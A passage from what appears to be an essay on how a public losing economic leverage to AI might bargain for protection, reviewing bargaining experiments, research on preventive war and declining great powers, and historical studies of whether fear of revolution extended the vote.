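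These methods are weaker against a government, which may control the courts that would collect the penalty and can change ownership law. Holding the government's chips abroad could put them out of its reach, but the host country would gain the leverage. That country might threaten seizure for its own purposes and ignore abuses against another country's citizens. A domestic trustee would be closer to the public but easier for the government to replace.

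Publics have relied on soldiers and officials refusing to carry out crackdowns, and AI systems that refuse unlawful orders could preserve that check. This would work only if a leader could not secretly retrain the systems or replace them with more obedient ones. Dividing control among a government, a legislature and independent inspectors would make either harder, but the division would fail if one party gained control of all three.

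Legislatures can also require governments to get their consent before using force. Patell and Guest point out that the wording of such a requirement matters. One American bill applied to combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. An attack by machines might fall outside it, because such an attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A law meant to protect citizens from their own government could have the same gap if it restricted only what soldiers and police officers may do.

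Elections regularly change leaders, so a promise has to bind the office and not only its current holder. A company's promise likewise has to bind future owners, since the company may be sold. Mohseni recommends building such commitments while people can still halt the transition, because they will negotiate any later commitment from a weaker position. Even an early commitment needs an enforcer who remains able and willing to act. If the public has lost all its leverage by the time the commitment has to be enforced, and AI systems do the enforcing, the public's protection depends on how those systems behave and who can change them.

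## Experiments on bargaining while power shifts

In the models, people who foresee a loss of power act before it happens and discount promises nobody can enforce. Historical cases are poor tests of either assumption, because a government that attacks usually has several reasons. Researchers have therefore paid volunteers to play the bargaining game, telling them in advance the odds, the cost of fighting and the coming shift in power.

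Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2016) separately varied Fearon's two main causes of war, private information and commitment problems. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This fits the theory, since a declining party that does better by fighting has reason to fight even without private information.

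### How many fought

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested a simple version of this bargaining problem on students in Nanjing. Two players divide 10 tokens in a first stage and another 10 in a second. The rising player proposes each division, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20, including any already divided. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

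By the second stage, fighting is worth 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1 token to the declining player. A rising player who has already handed over 1 token can keep everything else, so the declining player can count on the first 10 tokens at most. Fighting at once is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11, so in theory the declining player always fights. In a second version, the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage is 70%. Fighting at once is then worth 9, so an offer of 9 or 10 should prevent a fight.

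Eighty students played each version for 20 rounds, changing partners. Declining players fought at the first stage in 56.6% of rounds in the version where, in theory, they always should, and in 41.0% in the version where they never should. Some of the fighting in the second version was a response to low offers, since rising players offered 9 or 10 tokens only about half the time. When rising players offered all 10, the rates were further apart, at 46.8% and 25.1%.

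Abbink and colleagues then changed the cost of fighting, with 40 students in each new version.

| Version | Value of fighting at once | Predicted to fight | Fought | Fought when offered all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight costs 1 token | 15 | 100% | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Standard version | 11 | 100% | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| First-stage chance of 70% | 9 | 0% | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Fight costs 9 tokens | 7 | 0% | 26.8% | 7.8% |

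Fighting became steadily more common as its value rose, whereas in theory the rate should jump from 0 to 100% at a value somewhere between 9 and 11 tokens.

The 43% who held back in the standard version gave up very little. They could take up to 10 tokens for certain or fight, a gamble worth 11 tokens on average with a 20% chance of losing 5. A token was worth about three US cents, and a cautious person might sensibly take the 10. Holding back is harder to explain when a fight costs 1 token. Over a quarter of the players whose power was declining still accepted instead of fighting, although fighting was worth at least 50% more than any amount they were sure to get.

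Declining states start wars far less often than these students fought. In the game, the shift is certain, the fight ends at once, and the winner keeps the prize, which removes most of the reasons for waiting that theorists have proposed. Perhaps those reasons, more than a failure to see the problem, explain why preventive action is rare. But the students also risked only a few cents, so they had much less to fear from fighting than a government does.

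Some declining players fought when they could expect more tokens from accepting the offer, and this seems to have helped them. When a fight cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but declining players reliably accepted only when the offer reached 10, half of the total. Rising players learned to offer that much. Declining players ended up with 9.0 tokens on average instead of the predicted 7.

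### Promises, talk and repetition

Another version kept the standard odds and costs, but the computer enforced whatever the rising player promised for the second stage. This should have eliminated fighting, but the rate fell only to 44.3%, partly because 42.2% of the offers were worth less than the 11 tokens that a fight would bring. Declining players fought after 59.8% of those poor offers, but also after 31.8% of the adequate ones.

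In theory, being able to make a binding promise raises the rising player's earnings from −1 to 9 tokens. In the experiment, the rising player's earnings hardly changed, from 3.7 to 3.6, while the declining player's earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. Some rising players offered too little to prevent a fight, and others offered more than necessary. If real owners or governments make similar mistakes, they may see less benefit in binding themselves than the models suggest.

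In the standard version, rising players could announce a plan for the second stage but did not have to follow it. These announcements had no measurable effect on fighting. Declining players were right to ignore them, because rising players handed over an average of only 0.47 tokens in the second stage. This low average is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because a rising player who has already given away the first 10 tokens can keep the next 10 and still have an equal split.

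Fighting fell sharply, to 28.9%, when players could exchange messages for two minutes before each round, even though nobody could enforce what they said. Many pairs settled on equal shares, either as 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or as 5 in each. Declining players rejected 66.1% of first-stage offers of 5 tokens without messages, but only 31.2% with them. Abbink and colleagues doubt that trust in the announced plans explains the improvement, because the size of the plan still had no measurable effect. But a declining player who accepts 5 tokens in the hope of an equal split is relying on the other player for the rest.

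It is unclear how far this result applies to a public and its rulers. In the laboratory, one person bargains for each side, so nobody has to win over allies or worry that others will free-ride.

Fighting also fell, to 37.4%, when the same two students kept their roles for all 20 rounds. But the declining player got the 80% chance back at the start of every round and could punish a rising player who had been stingy in the previous round. This player resembles the public in Acemoglu and Robinson's model whose threat of revolt keeps returning, not one that loses its leverage for good.

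Promises are often only partly enforceable. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested the effect of such promises with 160 students in Argentina. In the experiment, a ruler wants a citizen to work hard, but the citizen expects the ruler to tax away the proceeds. The ruler's promises had a 0%, 25% or 75% chance of being binding. Only large increases in that chance significantly raised what the two produced together. A public may therefore gain little more from a promise with a 25% chance of being binding than from no promise at all.

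As in Nanjing, behaviour was less extreme than the theory predicted. Players cooperated more than predicted when promises were weak and less than predicted when promises were strong.

The Argentine study also tested something close to an extension of the franchise. In one treatment the ruler could make no promises, but the citizen could make a binding one to pay a ruler who gave up power. This also raised the joint total, so players could use a transfer of power to get around the ruler's commitment problem. But the citizen's promise was enforced, and newly enfranchised voters have no such way to guarantee that they will compensate the old elite.

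### When the future matters more

A long future together usually helps people cooperate, but it can make fighting more likely when power is about to shift. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) by varying the chance that a game would continue.

Players divided a $1 prize in each period, after which the computer either continued or ended the match. The declining player had a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first period and 30% from then on. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner received the whole prize each period until the match ended.

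When the game had a 70% chance of continuing, fighting at once was worth about $2.13 to the declining player. Waiting was worth only $1.56 even if the rising player gave up the whole first prize. When the chance was 30%, fighting was worth only $0.80, and a first offer of about $0.73 would match it. The model therefore predicts that declining players reject every first offer at 70% and none at 30%.

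Thirty-six students played each version, each facing 11 partners once and then all 11 again. In the first set of matches, rejection rates were nearly the same in the long game (54%) and the short one (55%). In the second set they were 63% and 51%, a gap that is only weak evidence by itself (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer for offers of 70 cents or more, of which declining players rejected 61% in the long game and 35% in the short one.

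In the long game, 39% of these good offers still led to peace, although the declining players who accepted them gave up at least a quarter of what fighting was worth. Low offers help explain why so many players fought in the short game. The average offer in its second set was 63 cents, below the 73 that should have been enough for peace.

Students seem to have needed practice to see the problem. Tingley looked for the same effect in a game theory class by comparing students who played before a lecture on repeated games with students who played after it. Those who had heard the lecture rejected first offers 9 percentage points more often, but the uncertainty ranged from 5 points less often to 25 points more often. The main experiment provides better evidence, and its result is discouraging for a public that will lose its leverage only once and cannot practice.

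Tingley varied only the probability that the game would continue and did not measure the players' patience. An official who cares little about events after the next election might behave like a player in the short game, but this experiment did not test that.

### When an advantage fades slowly

Power shifted in one jump in all of these games, but *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) spread the shift over 21 periods in an experiment with 296 students at Shandong University. The declining player's strength fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in equal steps. In each period either player could leave an even split in place or challenge it. A challenge destroyed 10% of the prize, divided the rest according to strength, and cost the challenger a further 1%.

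At the start, a declining player could get 71% of the prize by challenging but only 50% by keeping the peace. In theory, such a player challenges in each of the first eight periods and then stops. But a challenge won a larger share for that period only and could not secure a share of later ones. The experiment therefore shows how readily people use an advantage while they have it, which is only part of what preventive action requires.

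The prize grew over time for some pairs, shrank for others and stayed constant for the rest. The trend made a difference, although it should not have.

| Prize over time | Challenges by declining players in the first eight periods | Declining players who never challenged in those periods |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 77.9% | 12.5% |
| Constant | 67.8% | 20.0% |
| Growing | 55.0% | 26.0% |

Fighting did not forfeit the prize's growth, unlike in the earlier war example. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people dislike starting conflicts and hope that others will return their restraint. When the prize is growing, a declining player is strong while the prize is small and weak once it is large, so the player gives up little by holding back early in the hope of being spared later.

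The hope had some basis. Pairs that kept the peace in the first period had conflict in 37.7% of later periods, against 78.0% for pairs that began with a conflict, though the first group may simply have been more peaceful throughout. But once the rising players had a clear advantage, they challenged in 75.0% of periods even when the prize was growing, and in nearly 90% when it was constant. A public that expects AI to make everyone richer could share these students' hope, fail to act while it is strongest, and be disappointed as they were.

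### How people react to a rising country

Laboratory games have players called A and B and leave out nations, soldiers and history. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley instead had 1,372 Americans read about an imaginary island shared by the United States and another country. The other country was going to become either slightly or much more powerful, and it wanted a small piece of the American territory. Respondents were more willing to refuse, and so start a conflict, when they expected the large shift.

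That difference disappeared when the story added that both countries would publicly agree to the new division. The agreement had no enforcer, so under the commitment models it should have reassured nobody. Yet people who read about it mentioned future exploitation less when explaining their answers. They may believe that governments generally keep their word or that breaking it would damage a country's reputation, and Tingley could not separate these explanations. Either way, the result suggests that an unenforceable public promise can calm a public that is losing power.

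In the largest group of explanations, people followed the logic of the models and argued for using American power while it lasted. Others focused on the deaths and expense of a war, or looked for a way out such as diplomacy or selling the island. Most laboratory games allow no such way out. In an experiment registered by Dong and Huang (2026) in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, a declining player can instead spend 2 points to improve its odds in a later fight, much as a country might use sanctions to slow a rival.

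A further 1,388 Americans read a story in which the United States had already grown stronger and could demand more of the territory. Most did not want it to. Some wrote that might does not make right, and others that the country should honour its agreements. Support for taking land was higher after a large gain in power, but only when the story included a sentence saying that many Americans were unhappy with the existing division.

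People thus seem to fear another country's rise more than they would want to exploit their own country's. If rising parties are this restrained, some preventive action would respond to a danger that does not exist. But the respondents gave up nothing real when they turned down imaginary land, and the Shandong students, who were playing for money, usually exploited their advantage once they had it.

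## Statistics on wars and on great powers in decline

Governments that are losing power seem to fight less often than the students in Nanjing did, but published counts of war range from one case in eighteen to three in four. The counts differ mainly because some researchers start from a list of wars, some from a list of states in decline, and some from a list of famous rivalries.

### How many wars are preventive

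*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) covers the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 that had more than 1,000 battle casualties. Lindley classes a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state that accepted the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. Depending on the exact rule, 19% to 33% of the wars qualify, and Lindley's best estimate is 29%. That is about 23 wars in 182 years, or one every eight years worldwide.

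The databases do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so Lindley cannot separate preventive wars from pre-emptive ones. The rule also does not account for motives, so a war would not qualify if the attacker wanted its neighbour's land and also feared its neighbour's growth. The wars that do qualify look odd as preventive wars, because the attackers had less than half the power of the states they attacked. By contrast, the political scientist Jack Levy argues in *Preventive War* that the preventive motive is strongest when a state can still win with tolerable losses, and he treats Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception.

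Levy doubts that anyone can sort wars into preventive ones and others. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), he wrote that the strength of the preventive motive depends on how fast leaders expect to lose ground, how far behind they expect to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and their chances of victory. He later wrote that he could think of no war that this motive alone was enough to cause. Even where a war would not have happened without it, other causes may have been just as necessary, as he thinks was true of Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956.

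It can even be hard to say who started a war. Levy notes that leaders with a preventive motive sometimes provoke the other side into moving first, so that it takes the blame. In 1914 German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilize before they did.

Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, tried to code the motives for wars since 1648. He found that rising, great and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security and far more often fought for standing. He and Lindley are probably counting different things; otherwise this would be hard to reconcile with Lindley's 29%. Lebow asks for the principal motive, and a fear of decline could tip a government into a war that it wanted mostly for prestige.

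### Do states attack rivals that are about to grow?

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, set motives aside and tested, for pairs of states, whether a state is attacked more often when its prospects are improving. Because the theory is about what leaders expect, which a measure of present power does not capture, they built a statistical model of future power and used it to estimate each state's chance of winning a later war. They found that when that chance goes up, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war now.

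A simpler design would compare conflict with the changes in power that actually followed. Williams sets up a test of this kind in the textbook chapter *Commitment Problems*, with one row of data for each pair of states in each year. But war also changes power. A country that loses a war will be weaker five years later, and that weakness could look like a cause of the war. A forecast avoids this problem if it uses only information from before the war.

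But a researcher's forecast may differ from what leaders believed. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy considers this expectation critical to their choice of appeasement. Governments also watch different parts of a rival's military, as when France worried most about the German army and Britain about the German air force.

Levy adds that the usual statistics on armies, economies and populations capture slow changes well but often miss sudden ones. They miss the Trans-Siberian railway, which would let Russia move troops to East Asia and was one reason Japan attacked in 1904. They also miss the arms Egypt bought from Czechoslovakia in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear programme. These are the large, rapid shifts that matter most in Powell's model. If such errors are roughly random, Bell and Johnson's result is more likely to understate the danger of sudden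 shifts than to overstate it, because random errors tend to make a real effect look smaller.

### Great powers that lost their rank

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, studied declining states instead of wars. They ranked the great powers by share of economic output and found eighteen cases since 1870 in which one fell in rank and did not recover its place for at least five years. These states usually responded with *retrenchment*, cutting foreign commitments to match shrinking resources. A retrenching state may withdraw troops, pass duties to allies, spend less on its army, or stay out of disputes it would once have joined.

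Declining powers retrenched in eleven to fifteen of the eighteen cases, according to *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center. War broke out close to the change of rank in one to four of the eighteen, or 6% to 22%. These figures include wars of any kind, so at most four were preventive wars, and possibly none were.

Over five years, the declining powers reduced their military personnel by 0.8% on average, while other great powers added 2.1%. Military spending grew by 2.2% in the declining powers and 8.4% in the others. Powers in steep decline signed 3.6 new alliance agreements, about twice the average for great powers. Declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

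The evidence that retrenchment works is weaker. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched later recovered their rank, while none of the three that did not retrench recovered theirs. But even if those three had the same 40% chance of recovery, there would be about a 22% chance that none of them recovered. The states that retrenched may also have been in less trouble to begin with.

In *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), which grew out of the article, MacDonald and Parent study sixteen cases and again find preventive war infrequent. Ma Xiangbo (2020), reviewing the book in *衰落大国战略收缩的机理* ("The Mechanism of Strategic Retrenchment by Declining Great Powers"), identifies Britain after 1946 and the Soviet Union after 1987 as exceptions to the general restraint. Both were highly belligerent as they declined, although by MacDonald and Parent's account neither fought a preventive war. Ma complains that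 the book explains which form retrenchment takes much better than why a state would choose it over war.

The sixteen cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the same countries recur. *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline*, a review in Defense One, notes that Britain is the declining power in six of them and Germany the rising power in eight. The pattern may partly reflect how Britain in particular handled decline. The review also argues that losing first place, and with it the power to set international rules, differs from slipping from third to fifth.

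The most damaging criticism is that the data leave out Germany in 1914, whose fear of Russia is the standard example of a preventive motive. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, notes that the case is missing because Germany had not lost its economic rank. States with a preventive motive act before they fall behind, so a list of states that have already fallen behind will tend to leave such states out.

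Zelikow would rather list the times when a country seriously debated its own decline. MacDonald and Parent prefer to use output because it is objective and comparable across countries and periods. Zelikow thinks a list based on debates might be three times as long and would still support their main argument, but his own examples are mixed. China was probably declining relative to the United States during the famine of 1958–62, when it broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, it retrenched and reconciled with the United States.

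### How both findings can be true

An expected shift in power can multiply the risk of war and still leave it small. A world of 50 states contains 1,225 pairs. If 79 wars broke out over 182 years and each involved a single pair, the average pair would have about one chance in 2,800 of going to war in any year. If, for illustration, an expected shift tripled that risk, it would rise to about one in 940, or roughly 1% over ten years. Neighbours with a quarrel run a much higher risk than this average, which includes many pairs with nothing to fight about.

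The same reasoning applies to great powers. Suppose a great power ordinarily has a 5% chance of war around the time of a change in rank, and decline raises this to 15%. Eighteen cases would then produce between two and three wars on average, which is within MacDonald and Parent's range of one to four. The other fifteen or so would pass peacefully, and a historian could reasonably conclude that decline seldom leads to war.

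MacDonald and Parent's eighteen cases can show that war is not the usual response to decline, but they are too few to rule out that decline makes war several times more likely. If the risk of war in each case were 5%, there would be a 77% chance of seeing no more than one war. If the risk were three times as high, at 15%, that chance would still be 22%.

The 26% fall in disputes runs counter to Bell and Johnson's result, and this arithmetic does not explain it. But a state can start fewer disputes overall while becoming more likely to start one with a particular rival. For example, a great power might have a 10% chance of starting a dispute in a given year, with 1 percentage point coming from disputes with the rising state and 9 from disputes with everyone else. If decline doubled the first figure to 2 points and cut the second to 5.4, the total would be 7.4%, which is 26% lower.

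The two studies also look at different moments, since Bell and Johnson examine shifts that lie ahead and MacDonald and Parent examine states around the time they are overtaken. Schub's *Unfair fights*, a study of nuclear programmes in their early stages, suggests that the timing matters. It finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger, and that the approach to equality, which many scholars consider the most dangerous point, is not especially risky. In the basic model of war, by contrast, the risk depends on the size of the rise and hardly at all on the starting point. Schub adds that the stronger side loses less in a very unequal fight and that the outcome is more certain. MacDonald and Parent's cases all involve one great power passing another, so they may be among the less dangerous shifts.

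Scholars still disagree about how steep or rapid decline affects a state's behaviour. The political scientist Dale Copeland holds that the deeper a state expects to fall, the more drastically it will act. Levy also expects rapid shifts in power to make war more likely, because they leave less time to find allies or rearm. MacDonald and Parent, however, find that the faster a state falls, the more it retrenches. They argue that deep decline usually comes from social and economic weaknesses that a victory abroad would not cure. Their hardest cases only partly support this finding. According to Ma, Russia after 1903 and France after 1925 declined steeply and retrenched, but less than the theory predicts, and both later suffered for it.

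The data show that declining powers were more cautious than others, which could have several causes, and they leave out states that fought because they saw decline coming. They do not establish Parent's stronger claim, made to the University of Notre Dame, that "decline is one of the biggest causes of peace".

### Why Allison's count is so different

The political scientist Graham Allison reached a much gloomier figure of twelve wars in sixteen cases from the past 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists these cases, which are the basis for his book *Destined for War*. The name comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made their war inevitable.

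Allison counts contests for a leading position, while MacDonald and Parent count any lost place in the economic rankings, including many that few people remember. The wars Allison counts also need not be preventive, since the rising power may have started them. Four of the five centuries on his list include years before 1870, when MacDonald and Parent's data begin.

How cases get onto the list probably matters more. A replication study at New York University found that Allison's project never formally defined "rising power" or "ruling power" and relied on history books, using *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. Historians write more about rivalries that ended in war, which could inflate the share of wars on the list. Suppose, for illustration, that there had been 60 such rivalries and 12 led to war. If historians noticed all 12 but only one in twelve of the other 48,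 the list would have 16 cases and show a war rate of 75%, when the true rate was 20%.

Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, makes the same charge of selection bias and notes that Allison's appendix addresses the objection that the data set is too small. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* divides the sixteen cases by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. Alliances might explain the wars as well as power does, but a split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the sixteen cases can settle little.

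Allison's cases are still relevant. Contests for first place may be more dangerous than other changes of rank if, as the Defense One review argues, first place is worth more than any other. The review also objects to some of the peaceful cases. Britain and France accepted Germany's recovery after the Second World War under the protection of the United States, which was stronger than all three, so the peaceful outcome is a poor guide to cases without such a protector.

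### What carries over to publics

A great power in decline usually still has a lot of power. MacDonald and Parent call a state's decline deep if its share of the great powers' combined output falls by more than four percentage points within five years. Such a state is still a great power with an army, and they find that it is seldom an inviting target. By contrast, a public might lose most of its leverage if machines could replace its work, and it has no army of its own.

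Unlike millions of workers, a state also has a central body that can decide for it. A cabinet that sees decline coming can close a base or sign an alliance within months, even if interest groups object. Unions and parties can act for some workers, but they have to win over their members first, and may depend on dues and votes from people in the jobs that are disappearing.

Retrenchment is even harder for a public to copy. Britain could leave the defence of distant places to its allies and concentrate on what mattered most. An ordinary household's largest commitments are rent and food, and cutting them makes the household poorer without making anyone else need its work. The nearest equivalent might be for unions to give up weak positions and concentrate on the few jobs that could still halt an economy, or for workers to ally with small firms and other groups that also fear the owners of AI.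 Either could slow the loss of leverage. Six of the retrenching states regained their rank, but they could rebuild their economies. Retraining can't restore a public's old position if machines learn the new work as quickly as people do.

Great powers could refrain from preventive war partly because retrenchment gave them another way to protect what they had. The low rate of preventive war is therefore weak evidence that a public losing its leverage could safely wait.

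## Historical evidence on whether fear of revolution extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that unrest led rulers in nineteenth-century Europe to extend the vote, and that rulers did so because the public would not have trusted them to keep paying. Researchers have found considerable support for the first claim but much less for the second.

### Revolutions abroad as a measure of fear

Nobody can observe how likely a past government thought a revolution was. Local riots and strikes are a poor measure, because a bad harvest or political quarrel may cause both unrest and reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore used revolutions in other countries to measure the threat. Danish politics did not cause a revolution in Paris, but news of one could frighten the Danish king and encourage protesters in Copenhagen. As revolution spread across central Europe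 in March 1848, Frederick VII of Denmark promised a constitution before the revolution reached his country.

Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main results on the 16 largest. An event counted only if it lasted at least a month and involved two or more armed groups that had wide popular support and controlled important parts of the state. In twelve western European countries, each additional revolution elsewhere was associated with a rise of nearly two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and 75% higher odds of a major franchise reform that year. If a country had a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year, its chance in a year with one more revolution abroad would be about 7%.

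They also report a long-run effect of around 30 percentage points, but in their equation a country would approach that figure only if there were an extra revolution abroad every year. The effect of a single revolution shrinks by about 7% a year, so roughly half of it remains after ten years. The decline could mean that some countries withdrew voting rights, or that countries further from the revolution caught up.

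Closer revolutions had a larger effect, as expected if rulers learned more from revolutions in places like their own. Aidt and Jensen estimate that a revolution 500 kilometres away was associated with a rise of about 2.4 percentage points in the share of men with the vote, compared with only 0.5 points for one 1,500 kilometres away. The effect was also weaker in more unequal countries, where elites had more to lose from letting the poor vote.

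The method works only if foreign revolutions affected reform by making a revolution at home seem more likely. Liberal ideas could have spread along the same routes and persuaded rulers without frightening them. Aidt and Jensen therefore compared countries within the same year, which removes the effect of any ideas that reached all of Europe at once. The estimate fell by about an eighth and became less certain. Accounting for the number of liberal writers in each country made little difference. These checks make it less likely that ideas alone explain the result, but can't rule this out, because ideas also spread most easily between neighbours.

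The dates fit the theory fairly well. The revolution in Paris began on 22 February 1848, and Luxembourg, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium all announced concessions in the second half of March. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, describes a similar result for sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, where droughts led to riots and the riots made democratic change more likely.

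This evidence does not show that rulers extended the vote because the public would not have believed promises of money. In Aidt and Jensen's model, rulers can extend the vote, repress the public or risk a revolt, but they cannot offer money. Aidt and Jensen also concede that a foreign revolution may simply have helped reformers within a divided elite by letting them warn their opponents of what would happen if they refused reform.

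### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread across much of southern and eastern England. Rioters burned haystacks, broke the threshing machines that were replacing them, and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an invented "Captain Swing". Most of the 2,818 riots fell between two general elections. The Whigs and Radicals, who favoured parliamentary reform, won 43% of English seats in the summer of 1830 and 57% in the spring of 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on the reform bill that became law in 1832.

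*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) compared 244 constituencies to see whether the riots had changed votes. Each riot within ten kilometres was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats reformers won, after allowing for their earlier support. The riots were not associated with the 1830 results, so they had not simply broken out in places that already favoured reform. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters reacted to what they saw for themselves.

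Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the reformers' 13.7-point gain to the riots, but the share calculated from their own figures is about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which comes to 4.5 points at 0.47 points per riot.

With two other methods, Aidt and Franck found effects two to five times as large. The first uses travel time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began. Labourers seem to have copied their neighbours, so the riots spread along the roads, and travel time helps to predict how many a constituency saw. Aidt and Franck argue that travel time affected the change in votes only through the riots. The second method matches similar constituencies. Effects this large could explain the whole gain, and Aidt and colleagues conclude that the reformers would have had no majority without the riots.

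Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, re-examined the data and rejected that conclusion. He attributes the larger estimates to the assumption that each riot had the same effect everywhere. Most riots broke out in the cereal-growing south-east, but Saiegh reports in his online appendix that estimates using the Sevenoaks method show no clear effect there after controlling for other differences between constituencies. The effect comes from the dairy-farming south-west. The riots also had a clear effect only in seats that no sitting member was defending.

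Saiegh estimates that the riots won the reformers between 23 and 30 seats. The government won its votes on reform by an average of 96.5. If 26 members had switched sides, its margin would have shrunk by 52, and the bill would still have passed the House of Commons. A broader measure of exposure to the riots raises the estimate to 46 seats, enough to cut the margin by 92 and leave almost nothing. Saiegh is probably right that the bill would have passed the Commons without the riots, but the larger estimate makes this less certain.

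The dispute also covers only the election, but the bill faced other obstacles. The House of Lords rejected it in October 1831, and in May 1832 the king refused to create enough new lords to pass it. He gave way after riots in the industrial towns. Fear may have mattered more in that crisis than in the election, but neither study tests this.

Peaceful pressure seems to have mattered too. Aidt and Franck found in an earlier draft that violence influenced the 1831 election but not how members of Parliament voted on the bill. Those votes were associated with demonstrations, meetings and petitions.

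### Who got the vote, and what Grey meant

The Reform Act of 1832 did not give the vote to the labourers who had rioted. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by admitting householders with some property. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would keep the poor and the radical politicians from joining forces.

A writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, saw it that way in November 1831. He compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. The rich man pays the five strongest and cleverest in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. Owners of AI could do the same by paying off the few workers who can still halt an economy.

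The best-known evidence that fear of revolution lay behind the 1832 Reform Act is a remark by the prime minister, Earl Grey, that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson quote it in support of their theory. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, points out that their quotation combines two statements from different occasions. Grey made this one in November 1830, before there was a bill. Osborne argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and not a rebellion. On this reading, Grey thought a modest reform would satisfy the country and make a larger one unnecessary.

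The speech mostly supports Osborne, since Grey was contrasting his plan with the sweeping changes that others wanted. But Grey also said that the country's safety depended on restoring the people's confidence in Parliament, and he was speaking in the month when the Swing riots peaked. On either reading, he meant to concede a little to avoid conceding more, which is different from promising to share the country's income.

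### Frequent unrest and Russia's reform of 1864

A stricter test of the commitment argument examines its oddest prediction, that rulers will give less power to people who can often threaten them than to people who rarely can. Other theories mostly predict that groups able to make more trouble gain more power.

Castañeda Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger tested whether fear of revolution led to wider representation in Russia's reform of 1864. The reform set up elected local assemblies soon after the end of serfdom and divided their seats among peasants, landowners and townspeople. Peasants received less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often in the preceding years. Because the records of unrest have gaps, the researchers also predicted unrest from the earlier extent of serfdom and from religious divisions, and the result held.

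This is the most direct support for the theory, but it is incomplete. The pattern of redistribution after the reform did not fit the idea that seats served as a commitment to redistribute. Officials may also have kept seats from rebellious peasants for fear of strengthening them, which is the danger Paine describes.

### Democracy by mistake

Unlike rulers in the commitment model, Louis-Philippe of France neither saw the danger of revolution clearly nor conceded in time. When his minister Adolphe Thiers urged him in 1848 to add fifty or a hundred thousand voters, he refused because he would lose his majority, and a revolution then overthrew him.

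Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, argues that democratization has followed rulers' mistakes more often than a deliberate choice to reform. He examined 270 democratizations between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of the term and more than 2,000 sources. Averaged across the definitions, 74% followed at least one serious mistake by the rulers. In 23% the rulers chose reform deliberately, and in the remaining 3% they lost power without any clear mistake.

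Treisman also checked how often the evidence fitted five theories of deliberate reform. A case can fit more than one theory, and some cases fit a theory only after an earlier mistake.

| Why rulers might choose to share power | Cases that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To make a promise of redistribution believable and so prevent revolution | 5% | Belgium, 1848 |
| To win votes for their own party | 5% | Britain, 1884 |
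| To persuade people to fight in a war | 5% | Italy, 1912 |
| To reduce patronage and corruption | 2% | Ottoman Empire, 1876 |
| To end a long deadlock between rival groups | 16% | Sweden, 1911 |
| At least one of these | 29% | |

The commitment theory fits only one case in twenty, although unrest came before 75–84% of democratizations. Often the unrest removed the ruler, and new rulers brought in the reforms. In other cases the protests had nothing to do with redistribution. Treisman's result can therefore be consistent with Aidt and Jensen's, because unrest can make reform more likely even if few rulers extend the vote to make a promise believable.

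The five theories of deliberate reform fit a larger share of cases in the period that Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind. Between 1828 and 1926, at least one of them fits 46% of cases. But Treisman also cites a 2012 study by Art, who looked for evidence that fear of revolution contributed to 16 Western democratizations in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Art found significant evidence in two cases and ambiguous evidence in three.

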